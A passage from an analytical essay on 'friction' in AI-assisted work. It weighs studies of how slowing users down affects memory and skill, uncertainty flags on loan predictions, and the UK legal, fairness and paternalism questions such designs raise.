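Effects on memory were less consistent. Later in the session, participants tried to reproduce what they had written, and the researchers scored their attempts from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.38 for texts written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for those written alone. The chatbot that only asked questions raised the score by 0.40, but drafting an answer first did not significantly improve it. When people had to pick out their own sentence from similar ones, only the question-asking and one-sentence designs helped significantly, and both required people to put most of the text together themselves.

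The results suggest that the kind of effort matters, although remembering one's own text is not the same as being able to write. Some people put their effort into getting around the obstacle, and one typed strings of repeated letters to meet the 20-word minimum. Chen and Gero warn against equating fewer requests for help with deeper engagement. They class the red box as a design that restricts access, and participants in their own study found the two designs of that type distracting.

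Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they charged points for AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people put six objects in order using logical clues. In the middle phase, some could spend points to have the AI reveal an object's position. People charged more points made about half as many requests (3.3 on average, against 6.7), although the evidence for this difference is weak. On the final puzzles, without AI, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered help for fewer points were slower.

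The number of requests did not predict how much someone improved, but the share of time they spent working before asking for help did. That result was barely statistically significant, and it is only an association because Wu and colleagues did not assign people to think for longer. Still, it fits the idea that delaying the first request could be more useful than adding an obstacle to every request.

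Maier and colleagues come closest to showing that a friction can protect skill. In September 2026 they reported an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that normally explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer on request. Between exercises, some saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full solution. Some got both the feedback and the points, and some got neither.

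The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by about half and raised the odds of success on the test by about half. For example, if people would have requested half the answers and got half the test questions right without the feedback, they would request about 32% of the answers and get about 60% of the questions right with it. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that the points affected either result.

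Unlike the red box, this feedback did not require the user to outperform the AI, so struggling users could receive it too. It also addressed the user's own learning rather than whether the user or the AI was more often right. But like the box, it combined several elements (a record of past requests, an explanation of their effects and a prompt to reflect), and the trial does not show which of them people needed.

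## When should a friction appear, and who should decide?

The red box appears only to people who outscore the model, and fewer people do so as models improve. If a model gets 95% of questions right, only people with a perfect score on the five-question quiz would see the box, as was the case for biology in the experiment.

People who get a perfect score may just be lucky. Someone who can answer 70% of the questions on a topic has a 17% chance of getting all five right (0.7⁵). The box would show this person that they get 10 out of 10 on average and the AI gets 9.5, although they actually make six times as many mistakes as the AI. Suppose 5 users in 100 are experts who get 97% right, and the other 95 get 70%. About 4 of the experts and 16 of the others would score five out of five, so about four in five people who see the box would be discouraged from taking advice that is better than their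 own judgment. A longer quiz would exclude most of the lucky ones, but reliably showing that a 97% expert is better than a 95% model would take several hundred questions.

Models are now about this accurate on the kind of question the experiment used. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% on a version of MMLU in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo. Text-davinci-003 came close only on three selected subjects in English. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports 90.1% on the original MMLU for a model it had not yet trained to be an assistant. The same model gets 92.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems much like the one about the wedding tables.

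### Preventing errors and preserving skill

Ibrahim and colleagues do not expect over-reliance to fade as models improve. They argue that a better model's errors are harder to detect because its answers are more convincing, and that people will still have to oversee AI for legal and societal reasons.

The point about convincing errors is a good reason to study over-reliance, but it doesn't clearly favour friction. A pause helps only if the person can find the mistake, which is harder when the mistake is convincing. Users also spend more time pausing per error as models become more accurate. When a model is right 30% of the time, ten pauses cover about seven errors. When it is right 95% of the time, twenty pauses cover about one, so if each pause takes five seconds, users spend 100 seconds for every error they have a chance to catch. That is a short time to spend checking a drug dose, but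 a long time in a trivia quiz.

A designer could therefore make friction depend on what is at stake. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes "calibrated friction", which increases with the risk of relying on a particular output. If the evidence is strong, the uncertainty low and the stakes limited, the user gets the answer with little interruption. The paper also notes that an interface sometimes draws people's attention to the wrong sign of reliability, which slowing them down won't correct.

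A different argument for friction is that people need to maintain their skills, because they can't oversee work they no longer understand. This argument would hold even if the model never made a mistake.

Calculators are an obvious counterexample, since few people regret getting slower at mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a calculator is highly reliable and replaces one narrow skill, while a language model may weaken reasoning, writing and judgment at once, and is not yet reliable enough across these areas to make the loss safe. The argument about reliability gets weaker as models improve. The argument about breadth is stronger, because people use these abilities for almost everything, including deciding whether to believe an AI.

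If the aim is to build skill, the reversed formula that Collins and colleagues printed by mistake would work rather well, because it slows down people who know less than the model. But a strong model knows more than nearly everyone on nearly every topic, so the formula would need a second condition, that the person has some reason to be able to do the task alone. A trainee doctor reading scans would meet this condition, while a tourist translating a menu probably wouldn't. A designer can't tell from a quiz score whether a user meets it.

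Another option is to require everyone to engage with the task before they can unlock the AI's help. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) explores a design of this type. It avoids estimating anyone's ability, but it delays people who had nothing to gain from trying first. The paper acknowledges that such constraints can add needless delay.

### Flagging uncertain predictions

The expertise rule treats all questions on a topic alike, although a model is usually more certain of some answers than others. A designer could instead slow people down only where the model is uncertain. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues examine this idea for models that choose between two labels, such as "low risk" and "high risk" for a loan applicant. Three of the six authors, including Bhatt, also worked on the friction paper.

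In their version of selective friction, the loan officer always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if the model is uncertain. The flag adds no click or delay, so it is a friction only in that it is meant to prompt more thought. The click rates from the red box experiment are therefore of little use in judging it, since its effect depends on what people do with a prediction they have already seen.

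To measure uncertainty, the authors use Shannon entropy. For two outcomes, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for one of them, say that the applicant will repay. H is 0 when the model is certain either way and 1 when it puts the chances at fifty-fifty. The bank chooses a threshold, and every prediction at or above it gets a flag. Suppose the bank chooses 0.8. An applicant with a 90% probability of repaying has an entropy of 0.47 and gets no flag. At 70%, the entropy is 0.88, so the officer sees "low risk" with a flag. In effect, this bank flags everyone with a probability between about 24% and 76%.

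These flags are reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Sargeant and colleagues assume that the model is well calibrated over all applicants, so that 70% of the people it rates at 70% do repay, but may not be within particular groups. If 85% of the people rated at 70% in one group repay, the correct probability would give them an entropy of 0.61, which is below the threshold. The bank would be flagging them only because its model underrates them. This could happen to groups whose credit records are short or patchy, sometimes because lenders discriminated against them in the past.

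Entropy also doesn't show why the model's prediction is uncertain. The model may have too little information about an applicant, or the applicant's future may be hard for anyone to predict. The loan officer can help with the first problem by asking for more documents, but not with the second.

This trigger is harder to use with a chatbot, because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways and an answer may be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues note that uncertainty is still harder to compute reliably for language models than for earlier predictive models.

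### What people do with the flag

When an officer sees a flagged prediction, there are four possible combinations of prediction and decision:

| Flagged prediction | Officer's decision | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuse the loan | The officer ignores the flag and passes on the model's bias |
| Low risk | Refuse the loan | The officer acts on prejudice, or on a dislike of uncertain predictions |
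| Low risk | Grant the loan | The officer hasn't looked further, and the borrower later defaults |
| High risk | Grant the loan | Officers make this exception mostly for people who are already well off |

Sargeant and colleagues are most troubled by the second case. The applicant would have got the loan if the officer had followed the model, so the flag may have made things worse. In the fourth case, friction could do the most for a group that the model underrates, but the authors doubt that officers would often use it that way. They cite a 2023 working paper by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which found that most people who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance. They describe this as evidence about lenders, but the working paper is about American judges deciding on bail, so it bears more directly on their other case study, in which a judge sees a prediction of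 whether someone will reoffend.

Courts have some experience with warnings of this kind. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, but required five written warnings with every report. One was that some studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders. Critics doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, because judges have little means of evaluating the tool and the score may sway them anyway. Unlike these warnings, a yellow flag appears only in certain cases, but if a model is uncertain about half the people it assesses, judges will probably get used to the flag too.

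### Friction and abstention under UK law

The main alternative is selective abstention, which withholds uncertain predictions altogether, much like the algorithmic resignation that Bhatt and Sargeant proposed in 2024. Sargeant and colleagues argue that abstention creates two tracks, where some applicants get a quick decision that draws on the model and others wait longer for one that depends more on which officer handles their file. If a group's credit records make the model less certain, more of that group's members end up on the slower track, even if they are just as likely to repay.

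Under the Equality Act 2010, this could be indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The authors think direct discrimination is unlikely, because entropy depends on too many things to stand in for race or sex. A bank can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as making fewer wrong refusals. To do so, it would have to address less harmful alternatives, such as recalibrating the model or showing the prediction with a flag.

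Sargeant and colleagues find friction legally preferable because it is one of those alternatives. Every applicant goes through the same process, and the officer loses no information. But a bank could still lose a case if its flags led officers to refuse more people from a protected group without good reason. The paper is a legal analysis with hypothetical cases and no experiment, and the authors say they don't know whether flags improve decisions.

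They also see a risk that friction becomes a "compliance device". Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people have certain safeguards against a decision made solely by a machine, including the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. These don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved. A bank could add a yellow flag and an officer who nearly always agrees with the model, and argue that a person made the decision. Bhatt and co-authors recommend that officers record whether and why they agreed with each prediction, but note that nobody yet knows which kinds of record improve decisions. Writing down a reason is also a friction, and probably a stronger one than the flag.

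### Paternalism and unequal burdens

Slowing people down for their own good is mildly paternalistic. Collins and colleagues address this in an ethics statement at the end of the friction paper, adopting Thaler and Sunstein's view that leaving everyone's access unchanged is also a choice. They are right, since somebody decided that one click should be enough, but it follows only that designers are responsible for whatever they choose. A company could defend a ten-page cancellation form in the same way, so the argument doesn't help us tell helpful friction from sludge.

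Their other defence is that users keep their access. This is fairly convincing when someone is using a chatbot at home, because the second click takes a few seconds and anyone who dislikes it can use a different chatbot. Still, small delays add up, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* warns that too much friction obstructs reliance that may be justified.

Asking users what they want doesn't fully settle whether a friction should appear. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers who used AI to come up with ideas. One of them copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, yet rejected friction outright. Overriding that designer's wishes requires good evidence that the friction would help, and such evidence is lacking for the red box. Letting people choose a friction in advance, as the office workers did when they moved their work email to a separate app, avoids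 much of this problem but may reach fewer of the people who need it. *Drag or Traction* recommends explaining what a friction is for, but notes that making it easy to bypass may defeat its purpose.

Friction can also fall more heavily on some groups than on others, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. On a topic where the model is right 60% of the time, for example, four correct quiz answers bring up the box. If the members of one group can each answer 80% of the questions and the members of another 40%, about 74% of the first group will see the box, and 9% of the second. The first group has the better complaint if the box is just a nuisance, and the second does if it protects people's thinking. The authors want designers to be aware of such disparities and take precautions, but they don't say which precautions, or who should check.

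### When an employer or a company sets the rule

The fact that users keep their access matters less at work, where employees usually can't switch to another tool and their employer may record every click. An employee who clicks past a warning and turns out to be wrong will find that hard to explain, so a cautious one may treat the warning as a ban. The records that Sargeant and colleagues recommend could have this effect. A rule that depends on expertise also gives the employer a test score for each employee, which it could use when deciding pay or promotion.

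An employer often has a non-paternalistic reason to add friction. A bank that makes its loan officers stop and think is protecting the applicants, and it doesn't need the officers' permission. But the applicants are affected by the result, and they can't see the flag that prompts an officer to stop and have no say in the rule behind it.

A designer's promise to look for disparities is not enough for them. British public bodies have a legal duty to investigate. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant didn't have to prove that it was. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, according to Sargeant and colleagues. A refused applicant would have to show that the flags put their group at a disadvantage, probably without knowing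 who had been flagged. The 2025 Act makes this harder, because the right to meaningful information about a decision's logic now covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. If the flag and the officer together count as meaningful involvement, the applicant loses that right too. Banks would at least need to give a regulator figures on how often officers override flagged predictions for each group.

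A company that sells access to a chatbot has little reason to slow users down if it earns more when they use it more. If heavy users cost it money, it may want to slow them down to save money, and could present the extra click as a way to protect their thinking. Users can't tell why the company added the click just by looking at it. It would help them if the company published the rule for when it appears, tested whether it helps the people who see it, and let adults turn it off.
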